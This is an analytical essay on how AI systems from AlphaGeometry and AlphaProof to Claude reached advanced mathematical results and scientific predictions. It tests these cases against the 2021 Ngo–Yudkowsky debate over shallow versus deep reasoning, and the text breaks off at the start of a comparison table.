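Nate Soares, their moderator, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that good theorem proving is "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", or artificial general intelligence. When Joe Carlsmith, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, questioned this, Soares conceded that he had exaggerated slightly but still ventured that certain kinds of theorem proving come "just before the end". He considered the difference between good and bad theorem proving hard to define, which makes his forecast hard to check.

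A program that proved great theorems could still be as narrow as AlphaZero in Ngo's view, but in Soares's view it would soon be able to do nearly everything else.

### A geometry program and a laptop

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, solves geometry problems with a deduction engine and a neural network. The engine applies hand-written rules about angles, circles and ratios until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. It can't finish a proof that needs a point or line missing from the diagram, because there are infinitely many to choose from. The neural network then proposes one, and the engine runs again.

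Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The network might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that the triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so their angles match too.

The network learned without human proofs. A computer drew random diagrams, used the engine to derive every fact it could, and traced each fact's proof back to the points it used. If the proof used a point that the fact itself did not mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced about 100 million practice theorems, roughly 9 million of which needed an added point.

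AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone solved 14, or 18 when DeepMind gave it human rules of thumb for adding points to the diagrams. The points proposed by the trained model therefore appeared to bring the program close to gold-medal level.

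Shiven Sinha and colleagues then showed in 2024 how much could be done with a method that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun found in the late 1970s for proving geometry theorems by algebra. The method gives every point coordinates, turns the assumptions and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and divides the conclusion by the assumptions. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true, apart from degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

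For example, take a circle of radius 1 with a diameter from A = (−1, 0) to B = (1, 0), and a point C = (x, y) on the circle. The assumption is x² + y² − 1 = 0. The angle at C is a right angle if

(x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0

The left side multiplies out to x² + y² − 1, the same expression as in the assumption. The remainder is zero, so the angle is always a right angle. The method works without a diagram or any concept of an angle.

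In DeepMind's comparison, Wu's method had solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha's team solved 15 with it. When they combined the method with the kind of deduction engine that AlphaGeometry uses, they solved 21 on a laptop, with at most five minutes per problem and no neural network. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised AlphaGeometry's total to 27.

So a score near the silver-medal standard for people required no learned intuition. However, this success is stronger evidence about olympiad geometry than about mathematics as a whole, because Wu's method works only on problems that can be written as equations of this kind, and its calculations can become enormous.

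Guessing and then checking also works outside geometry. To prove that a physical system will stay stable, mathematicians look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system moves, like the energy of a ball settling in a bowl. These functions are hard to find but much easier to verify. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that a model from Meta found them for 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier programs.

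### AlphaProof and the proof checker

DeepMind extended the approach to other branches of mathematics with AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the basic laws of logic and from results it has already checked.

Checking each step makes a program much more likely to complete a long proof correctly. If a program gets each step right 99% of the time, it has only about one chance in 23,000 of getting every step right in a 1,000-step proof. If a checker rejects each bad step at once and the program tries again, the program needs about 1,010 attempts at steps to finish the proof. A self-driving car doesn't have this protection because it can't take back a mistake.

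AlphaProof began with a language model that DeepMind trained on code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 human-written proof steps in Lean. To get enough practice problems, DeepMind used another model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even mistranslations were useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or refute the resulting statements. The program searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. When Lean accepted a proof, training made the steps that led to it more likely.

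For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated millions of variations, such as special cases, and trained on those before returning to the original. In July 2024, it and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six olympiad problems, scoring 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz* (2025) cites this result as one of the signs of how fast AI was improving at mathematics. However, people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

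Varoquaux (2025) argued in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?* that mathematics and Go both suit this kind of training because a computer can easily tell whether it has won. This supports Ngo's comparison, which AlphaProof fits well. AlphaProof's main additions to the AlphaZero method were a language model and a supply of problems to replace the opponent. AlphaProof is also close to the shallow theorem-prover that Yudkowsky imagined in 2021.

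### General models take over

The next advance came from language models rather than specialised programs. In July 2025 an experimental model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limits and without Lean. AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100% on the 2026 olympiad. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also did.

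AI made similar progress in university mathematics. The Harvard Gazette reports that in the autumn of 2023, AI could solve only 30 to 50% of the problems from the first three weeks of Michael Brenner's graduate course in applied mathematics at Harvard. By the spring of 2025 it could solve the hardest ones, and Brenner redesigned the course.

These models had learned from text on a wide range of subjects, and their developers had also trained them to reason through problems in writing. Evidently, a gold medal didn't require the kind of specialised machinery that had earned silver. This makes contest results weaker evidence for domain-specific heuristics, since a general model may be using general abilities.

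Contests also leave out much of what mathematicians do. Unlike researchers, contestants work on problems that the organisers know a teenager can solve in a few hours, and they have decades of past problems to practise on.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the change in research to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October the company released 706 significant results at once. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had told Live Science that AI would soon "sweep through the literature" and settle thousands of conjectures, including a few high-profile ones.

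A sweep like that can mislead readers about how deeply a system thinks. If a program tries 10,000 problems and solves 700, the 700 are likely to be the ones that suited it. Three other results from 2026 are more informative because specialists had singled out the questions long before AI answered them.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, friction and outside forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*. Their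 combined running time was about 880,000 hours, or 100 years.

How much of the idea came from people is in dispute. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just announced a similar blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out friction, after working on it with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it, as Live Science reported that month. The agents may have carried out a human plan very quickly if Buckmaster is right, but they may also have found the plan if OpenAI is right.

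On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy help from AI, announced a stronger solution that needs no outside force.

### An algorithm nobody expected to exist

3-SAT is a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. Cleverer methods had reduced this to roughly 1.3^*n*, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the base could not be brought arbitrarily close to 1.

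In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this by finding algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. To see why that matters, imagine that the exponent were only the square root of *n*. A puzzle with 400 variables would then take about 2^20 steps, or a million, instead of 2^400. (The real exponents are not this small.)

How much humans contributed is clearest in Anthropic's case. The company reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. An idea that people can simplify so quickly is probably compact, unlike a huge list of cases.

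The idea was not necessarily deep. Most specialists believed that no such algorithm existed, so few would have spent years looking for one. Yudkowsky told Ngo that flashes of insight come to people "looking in nonrandom places". A program has no reputation to protect, so it can search where experts see no hope, and it may sometimes find something there that isn't very hard to see.

### The Riemann hypothesis

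That explanation can't account for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had believed and tried to prove since 1859. It implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis holds, the standard formula for estimating this number is off by at most about 1.1 million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes. He conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

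Few people expected a proof soon. Understanding AI reports that forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 a week before it arrived. In mid-October, 35 days before Alpöge released the proof, Tao said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050".

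Claude had already tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic published a result about the zeta function that an unreleased model had found when asked for a full proof. The result extended earlier work by human mathematicians, and Claude recommended that a number theorist check it.

Alpöge's proof, written with Claude, goes back to one that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. To show that an equation could not have too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero and very flat at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, even when each flat zero is counted several times. So if every solution counts *m* times, there are at most *d*/*m* solutions. With a degree of 1,000 and zeros that count 20 times each, there are at most 50 solutions.

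Flatness is defined by derivatives, and a whole number such as 17 doesn't have one. Alpöge had a toy problem in which two very different ideas could be combined, and he guided the work to the analogous problem for whole numbers. There he and Claude looked for a substitute for flatness in theta lifts, transformations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would serve the same purpose as making a zero count one more time. Claude proposed chaining about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, or about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

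*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished argument into three steps:

1. The chains of lifts, along with other heavy machinery from number theory, put a ceiling on certain sums over the primes. The ceiling holds throughout windows that stretch from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from a million to a billion, and there are such windows as far out as one likes.
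2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, its effect would show up in those windows and break through the ceiling. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The last two steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. The same argument covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of related functions.

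### Who did what

Alpöge says he chose the direction, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced, a version of Stepanov's argument without the flat zeros, and ends on 16 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

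Alpöge could not have supplied a plan for mathematics he had not mastered, so Claude was probably more than a fast assistant filling in a plan. But Claude's failure in August suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered too. The later attempt could also draw on OpenAI's result and perhaps on a better model, so his direction may not explain the whole difference. Nobody has reported whether the same model could have found the proof alone.

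Other mathematicians know that the proof is correct but don't yet understand it. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that the proof looked seriously complicated, that he doubted any human had been close to finding it, and that simpler ways to prove the hypothesis would follow (NTV, *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece*, 2026). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that reading a normal proof should leave you with a deep understanding of why something is true, and that he still had to do the work of understanding this one (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). James Maynard distinguished establishing a theorem from explaining it, and Shing-Tung Yau was confident that an explanation mathematicians can follow will emerge (TecnoAndroid, *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*).

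### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for a person to read. Lean's kernel checked it, and several other checkers confirmed the result. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. One of these checkers checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Verifying the proof also requires confirming that the theorem at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis and not just something that resembles it.

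The original's length does not show that Claude got there by sheer volume, because over 99.5% of it was unnecessary. On 25 November, five days after the first release, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than 1/200 as long as the original, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed it by computer. Alpöge conceded that the original contained a lot of rubbish and said that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told the magazine that mathematicians working together could probably cut a readable version to below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

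Some proofs are long because they require checking many cases. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check 1,936 arrangements. Twenty years later, other mathematicians had only reduced the list to 633. The Riemann proof shrank far more in five days, which suggests that much of its original length was unnecessary.

A formal proof is also longer than its idea because it has to include any background not yet in Lean, whereas a paper can cite a book. The required depth depends on the hardest step, and length is a poor guide to how hard that step is. A proof with a million routine lines and one brilliant idea requires more depth than an even longer proof that is all routine. The short version gives mathematicians a better chance of finding out whether this proof contains such an idea.

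### Many shallow steps?

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's method to Deep Blue's. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path through an immense tree of possible arguments, and the difficulty is finding it. On this account, AI succeeds because it has read the literature of every field and can search them all at once.

Zador tested the point about breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof scored highest on both of his measures. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined steps from different fields. But the sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names, he compared only five proofs, and he says he isn't a mathematician. A proof that has to build so much background from scratch might also touch many fields no matter who wrote it.

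The comparison with Deep Blue fails because even two options at each of 1,484,729 declarations would create more paths than any computer could search. Breaking the proof into lemmas, smaller results that lead towards the main one, makes a search manageable. The earlier example of a forty-step proof with ten options at each step has 10^40 paths. If someone divided that proof into ten lemmas of four steps, a program could prove each lemma by trying at most 10^4 paths, or 100,000 for the whole proof.

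That moves the difficulty to choosing the lemmas. Lean can check a proof of a lemma, but not whether the lemma is worth proving. Something has to judge which intermediate results are true, provable and useful, and poor judgement would send the search in the wrong direction for millions of steps. In the Riemann proof, part of that judgement came from Alpöge, and much of the rest must have come from Claude.

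Search with a checker therefore explains how AI could complete such a long argument without a mistake, but not where the plan came from.

### Or real abstraction?

In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like this one because they probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas (quoted in Understanding AI, from Patel's interview *Terence Tao*). Zador reports that the proof needed no new type of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. But it seems to contain a new connection. Stepanov's argument depended on flat zeros, and the new proof gives their role to something that looks entirely different. Recognising that two unlike things can do the same job is a good example of abstraction.

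The extension to the generalized Riemann hypothesis also suggests something more general than shallow heuristics, because tricks tailored to the zeta function would probably not work for a whole family of other functions.

It is less clear whose abstraction it was. Alpöge came up with the toy problem and the analogy with Stepanov, while Claude suggested how long to make the chain and worked out the technical parts. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence about AI on its own, since Anthropic's model had no human input and its idea may well have been compact. Together, the two results make it hard to deny that AI can form useful abstractions in mathematics, but we can't tell from either how often it does so or how much it has to search first.

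### Tao's general cleverness

In December 2025 Tao had proposed a position between these two. He doubted that current tools were close to general intelligence but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. By this he meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which may include chance, brute force or tricks from the training data. These methods often fail, but strict checking can filter out the failures on a scale no person could match. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which is less impressive once you know how it is done.

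Cleverness in this sense is general but not deep, whereas Ngo had imagined methods that might be shallow and narrow. Tao's description fits the generality of the 2026 systems better, because the models that prove theorems also write programs and hold conversations. It also explains why so many results arrived at once. A system that solves a small share of problems and can verify its solutions will produce hundreds of results if it tries thousands of problems.

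Tao evidently believed that this cleverness had a limit and that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond it. He was wrong about at least one of the two. Perhaps ad hoc methods reach much further than he thought, or perhaps the newest models have something more. His remark about tricks from the training data suggests a partial test. Stepanov's argument, theta lifts and most of the other tools were already in the literature, but the suggestion to use a chain of √X lifts is unlikely to have been a standard trick if experts find it astonishing. Cleverness will look like the better description if mathematicians trace the idea to an obscure paper, but it will be hard to call the idea ad hoc if they turn it into a method that proves other theorems, as Saha hopes.

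### How the forecasts did

Ngo was right that AI would master mathematics before it could do everything. AlphaProof also confirmed his guess that the techniques would be fairly close to those used for Go. The word "shallowly" describes Wu's method accurately and AlphaProof fairly accurately, but the proofs of late 2026 probably contain at least a few deep steps.

Soares's forecast is unresolved. AlphaProof won a silver medal at the olympiad while nowhere near general intelligence, so that result did not come just before the end. If he meant something like the Riemann hypothesis, only two weeks have passed since the proof. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields. Models might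 then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky's list of deep mental steps also included working out which questions to ask. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that this can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding can't tell what they need to know. The results of 2026 hardly test this ability, since the most famous of them answer questions people had already asked, including one that Riemann posed 167 years before Claude helped to answer it.

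## Proteins, storms and discovery: prediction without explanation

A computer can check a proof line by line, but scientists usually need experiments to test an idea. AI's clearest successes in science have come where people had already recorded a vast number of answers for a system to learn from, such as the shapes of proteins and the paths of past hurricanes.

### From a string of letters to a shape

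A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty main kinds, so biologists can write it down as a string of letters. The chain folds into a particular shape, and what the protein does in a cell depends on that shape. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, measuring this shape is slow because researchers have to purify the protein, often get it to form crystals, and then locate its atoms with a technique such as X-ray crystallography.

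DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its string of amino acids. It also uses similar strings from other organisms, lined up letter by letter, for clues to the shape. Suppose the 20th amino acid in a chain usually has a positive charge and the 85th a negative one, but in some species the charges are swapped. The two probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one would have spoiled the attraction between them. One such pair is weak evidence, but a few hundred pairs rule out nearly every shape.

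AlphaFold 2, from 2020, keeps one table for the related strings and another for the pairs of positions in the chain. It repeatedly uses each table to update the other, then turns the result into coordinates for the atoms. It learned to do this from many thousands of shapes that laboratories had measured. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, produces the coordinates by diffusion, as image generators do, starting with atoms scattered at random. It can also predict how a protein binds a smaller molecule, such as a drug. Both versions give each part of the structure a confidence score out of 100. A score above 90 means the prediction is very likely to agree closely with experiment.

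In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, which roughly measures how much of the protein chain is in the right place. Earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold, had reached 60% accuracy at best, according to The Scientist.

Newer systems have since overtaken AlphaFold 3. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, which some scientists call "AlphaFold 4". Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports that IsoDDE correctly predicted 50% of the pairings of protein and small molecule that were least like its training data, more than twice AlphaFold 3's share. From the sequence alone, it also found a hidden binding site on cereblon, a protein that scientists had assumed for more than 15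 years had only one. The finding matched a recent experiment. IsoDDE is proprietary, but Biohub (2026) released an open system, ESMFold2, based on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

### Did it learn any physics?

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the chain folds. It might still have learned some of the physics that holds molecules together, or it might only recognise patterns. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by disrupting the sites where proteins bind other molecules.

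They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail, which positively charged amino acids help to hold in place. The researchers altered the eleven amino acids closest to the ATP in three ways:

1. They replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP.
2. They replaced all eleven with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket.
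3. They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They then gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs. After the first change, all four still put the ATP in its usual position. After the second, two kept it entirely inside the pocket and the others kept it nearby. After the third, the ATP was still in the original pocket. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

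The researchers also ran detailed physical simulations, in which the ATP was bound 61% of the time in the normal protein, 42% after the glycine change, and never after the other two changes. So leaving the ATP in place was reasonable after the glycine change but badly wrong after the other two.

The programs' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test with a protein and drug-like molecule that were not in it. One of the four programs misplaced the molecule even in the normal protein. The other three placed it correctly there, then hardly moved it however the researchers altered the pocket.

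When someone changes eleven letters in a string of about 300, a database search still finds the same related strings. These make up most of the program's input, which is probably why it gives nearly the same answer.

The journal published the reviewers' objections in its *Peer Review File*. One reviewer pointed out that developers designed these programs for pairs of molecules that do bind, so their failure to recognise pairs that don't is unsurprising. Another noted that confidence scores had dropped below 90 after the changes, which a careful user would have taken as a warning. Reviewers also wanted tests on far more than a couple of proteins.

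In response, Masters and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 pairs. When it had placed the molecule correctly in the normal protein, it kept the same position more than half the time after each kind of change. The confidence scores didn't help much in spotting these errors. Among predictions that scored above 80, 78% were correct for the normal proteins, and 42 to 52% still had the molecule in the original position after the changes. So AlphaFold 3 responds to a ruined pocket, but not nearly enough.

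Physics-based programs can fail this test too when their calculations are crude. Masters and colleagues tried a quick method of estimating binding energy, and it rated the ATP as binding *more* tightly to the pocket full of phenylalanine than to the normal one.

AlphaFold 3 does better when the pocket stays the same and the molecule is new. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with 489 unpublished structures of molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, compared with 40% for a traditional docking program, which fits molecules into a fixed pocket using approximate physics. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on molecules unlike any in its training data. But it missed the movement in all 20 cases where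 a molecule caused a loop of the protein to swing open.

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, by contrast, accuracy depended strongly on similarity to the training data. The results may differ because this benchmark covered many proteins, whereas structures of Mac1 bound to other molecules were already public before AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. If so, AlphaFold 3 can fit new molecules into a familiar binding pocket but struggles when the pocket is new or altered.

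Kim and colleagues think such programs have learned specific patterns of interaction rather than deeper physics, which fits both their results and the ruined pockets. It is also consistent with a meta-analysis of 3,766 artificial proteins mentioned in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026). Physics-based scores helped identify the proteins that bound their targets, even when researchers already had the structure programs' confidence scores. If those programs had fully learned the physics, the extra scores should have added little. IsoDDE may have learned more of it, but outsiders can't run the same tests because they don't have access to the system.

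### Forecasting storms from old weather

Traditional weather models start from measurements of temperature, pressure and wind, then use equations for how air and heat move to calculate what happens next. DeepMind's WeatherNext contains no such equations. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 tropical storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). It predicts the weather a short time ahead, uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, and repeats this to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Each forecast takes less than a minute on one chip, so forecasters can run 1,000 versions and see in how many a storm turns dangerous.

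Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well. The centre's forecasters did worse on paths even though they could see the model's output, partly because they deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, so that nobody orders an evacuation and cancels it six hours later. The model's forecasts changed much more than theirs as Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii.

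This record comes almost entirely from the Pacific, because the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, Isaias, came in October, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model also did well on Isaias, correctly forecasting from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first had it heading for southeastern Louisiana.

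Forecasters can't explain WeatherNext's correct predictions, and its developers can't fully explain them either. Experts had assumed that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail about its core. WeatherNext uses data about 100 times coarser than traditional models do, and Google DeepMind says why it succeeds at this resolution is an open research question. As with chess, experts may have assumed that any method would need what theirs needed.

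The model still depends on physics, however. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that physics-based models produced the baseline on which the AI models trained (The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026)). Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere at once, so scientists use physics to fill the gaps in the historical record. WeatherNext therefore learned partly from the results of physics calculations, much as DeepMind's chess network learned from Stockfish's searches.

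Learned forecasts are weakest where data is sparse. In *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, Kieu (2026) explains that detailed observations come mostly from near the coast, while storms often strengthen over the open ocean. In September, Hurricane Polo went from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours. The European weather centre's AI model underestimated storms so badly that past averages predicted their strength better. In August, its developers added a correction that cut the error by two thirds in tests on the 2025 storms.

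### What AlphaFold leaves out

People can predict things they cannot explain. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from records of repeating cycles, long before anyone had a theory of gravity. But records are little help in building something that has never existed, which was roughly Yudkowsky's point about nanotechnology in his 2021 debate with Ngo.

Yudkowsky was thinking of a working version of the molecular machines in Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. He expected their inventors to need equations or other abstract concepts that nobody has yet. Ngo suggested that AlphaFold would then do only a very small part of the work. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that AlphaFold lacks both the concepts and "the machinery to invent those concepts" and to do anything with them.

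Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to keep finding cleverer ways to use narrow systems. For example, if they lacked enough simulations to train one system, they could train another to help generate more. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't work, because if you have too few samples to train the first system, you also have too few to train one that generates samples.

This reply seems too strong. DeepMind had AlphaFold 2 predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences, then trained it on the more confident predictions, which made it more accurate. People can also generate examples from known laws, as DeepMind did for AlphaGeometry. Walters's *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* describes PEARL, a rival to AlphaFold 3 whose developers added "physics-based synthetic data" to its training. But these methods work because people already have plenty of real data or know the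 relevant laws. They help much less in a field that lacks its basic concepts, the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

### A hypothesis about blindness

By 2026 people had also begun to use general language models for the parts of science that AlphaFold leaves out. The best-documented case is Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues describe it in *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Nature, May 2026).

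The team gave Robin the problem of dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Certain cells at the back of the eye swallow and break down the worn-out parts of light-sensing cells. After searching the literature, Robin proposed treating the disease by making these cells swallow more. It then suggested drugs that might do this, and the team tested them on cells in the laboratory.

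One drug that worked was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to find out which genes the drug affects. Its analysis of the results showed that ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats, had become more active. That gave the team a possible mechanism and a new target for drugs. Robin also picked out KL001, an experimental drug that acts on cells' daily clock. FutureHouse (2025) says nobody had used KL001 in people or proposed it for this disease.

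Narrow prediction like AlphaFold's played little part in Robin's work. Nature Asia reports that Robin ran on o4-mini and Claude 3.7, two general language models from 2025. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, the system produced all the hypotheses, data analyses and figures in the main text of the paper. People chose the disease, designed the sequence of steps Robin follows, and did the laboratory work. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that human analysts also confirmed its data analysis. The paper calls the approach "semi-autonomous".

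People set the problem, but AI did most of the reasoning that led to the hypothesis, and that reasoning was mostly general. It is less clear how deep the reasoning was. Some critics called the idea obvious in retrospect, and FutureHouse conceded that it was not a "move 37", AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol (The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*). Robin connected an existing drug to a known kind of cell, which doesn't require a new concept. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and many drugs that work there fail in patients.

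Even so, the result bears on Yudkowsky's 2021 debate with Ngo, in which he wondered whether, within five years, people might find any way to use shallow systems to produce correct science papers. If they did, he suspected, it would be because the system had learned shallow things that add up to something deep. Less than five years later, Robin did much of the intellectual work for such a paper. Nobody has looked inside its models closely enough to know whether they did this by adding shallow things up to deep ones.

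### Ten thousand thoughts and one laboratory

An AI scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden is closer to Yudkowsky's imagined scientist with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the system began with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A program found 735 logical rules in these facts. Combining the rules with chemical measurements gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then designed experiments, and robots did much of the laboratory work.

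A mechanical search produced the hypotheses, and some led to real findings. One was that the compound aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. But the researchers tested hypotheses about only five of the 16 amino acids, and they chose those five themselves.

Testing would be an even bigger problem for Yudkowsky's scientist. If only one thought in a hundred were a hypothesis worth testing, it would still produce 6,000 hypotheses in an hour, and a laboratory that tested ten a week would need more than eleven years to get through them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money. Each biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A shallow scientist could therefore succeed in mathematics by trying enough ideas, but in biology it would also need good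 judgement about which ones to test.

Google's Co-Scientist, which appeared in Nature on the same day as Robin, tries to supply this judgement with a tournament that compares hypotheses and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. In an earlier test, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer that the laboratory had worked out over several years but had not published. The system could not have copied the finished answer, though older papers may have contained clues, and one success is little evidence of how often the ranking is right.

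Co-Scientist can also use AlphaFold as a tool, a feature Google DeepMind (2026) is testing with some research partners. Isomorphic Labs (2026) likewise combines its prediction models with agents that reason about biology, though its drugs have not yet reached clinical trials. Ngo was right that people would find cleverer ways to use narrow systems, but one of the main ways they have found is to have a general system operate them.

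## What the cases share and where they differ

The leading AI systems in these tasks range from a chess engine that can only play chess to language models that prove theorems and hold conversations. The table compares the tasks on features that might explain the difference.

| Task | Cheap to check results? | Can a system practise in simulation? | How much error is acceptable? | How new is each case? | Leading systems | Typical failure |
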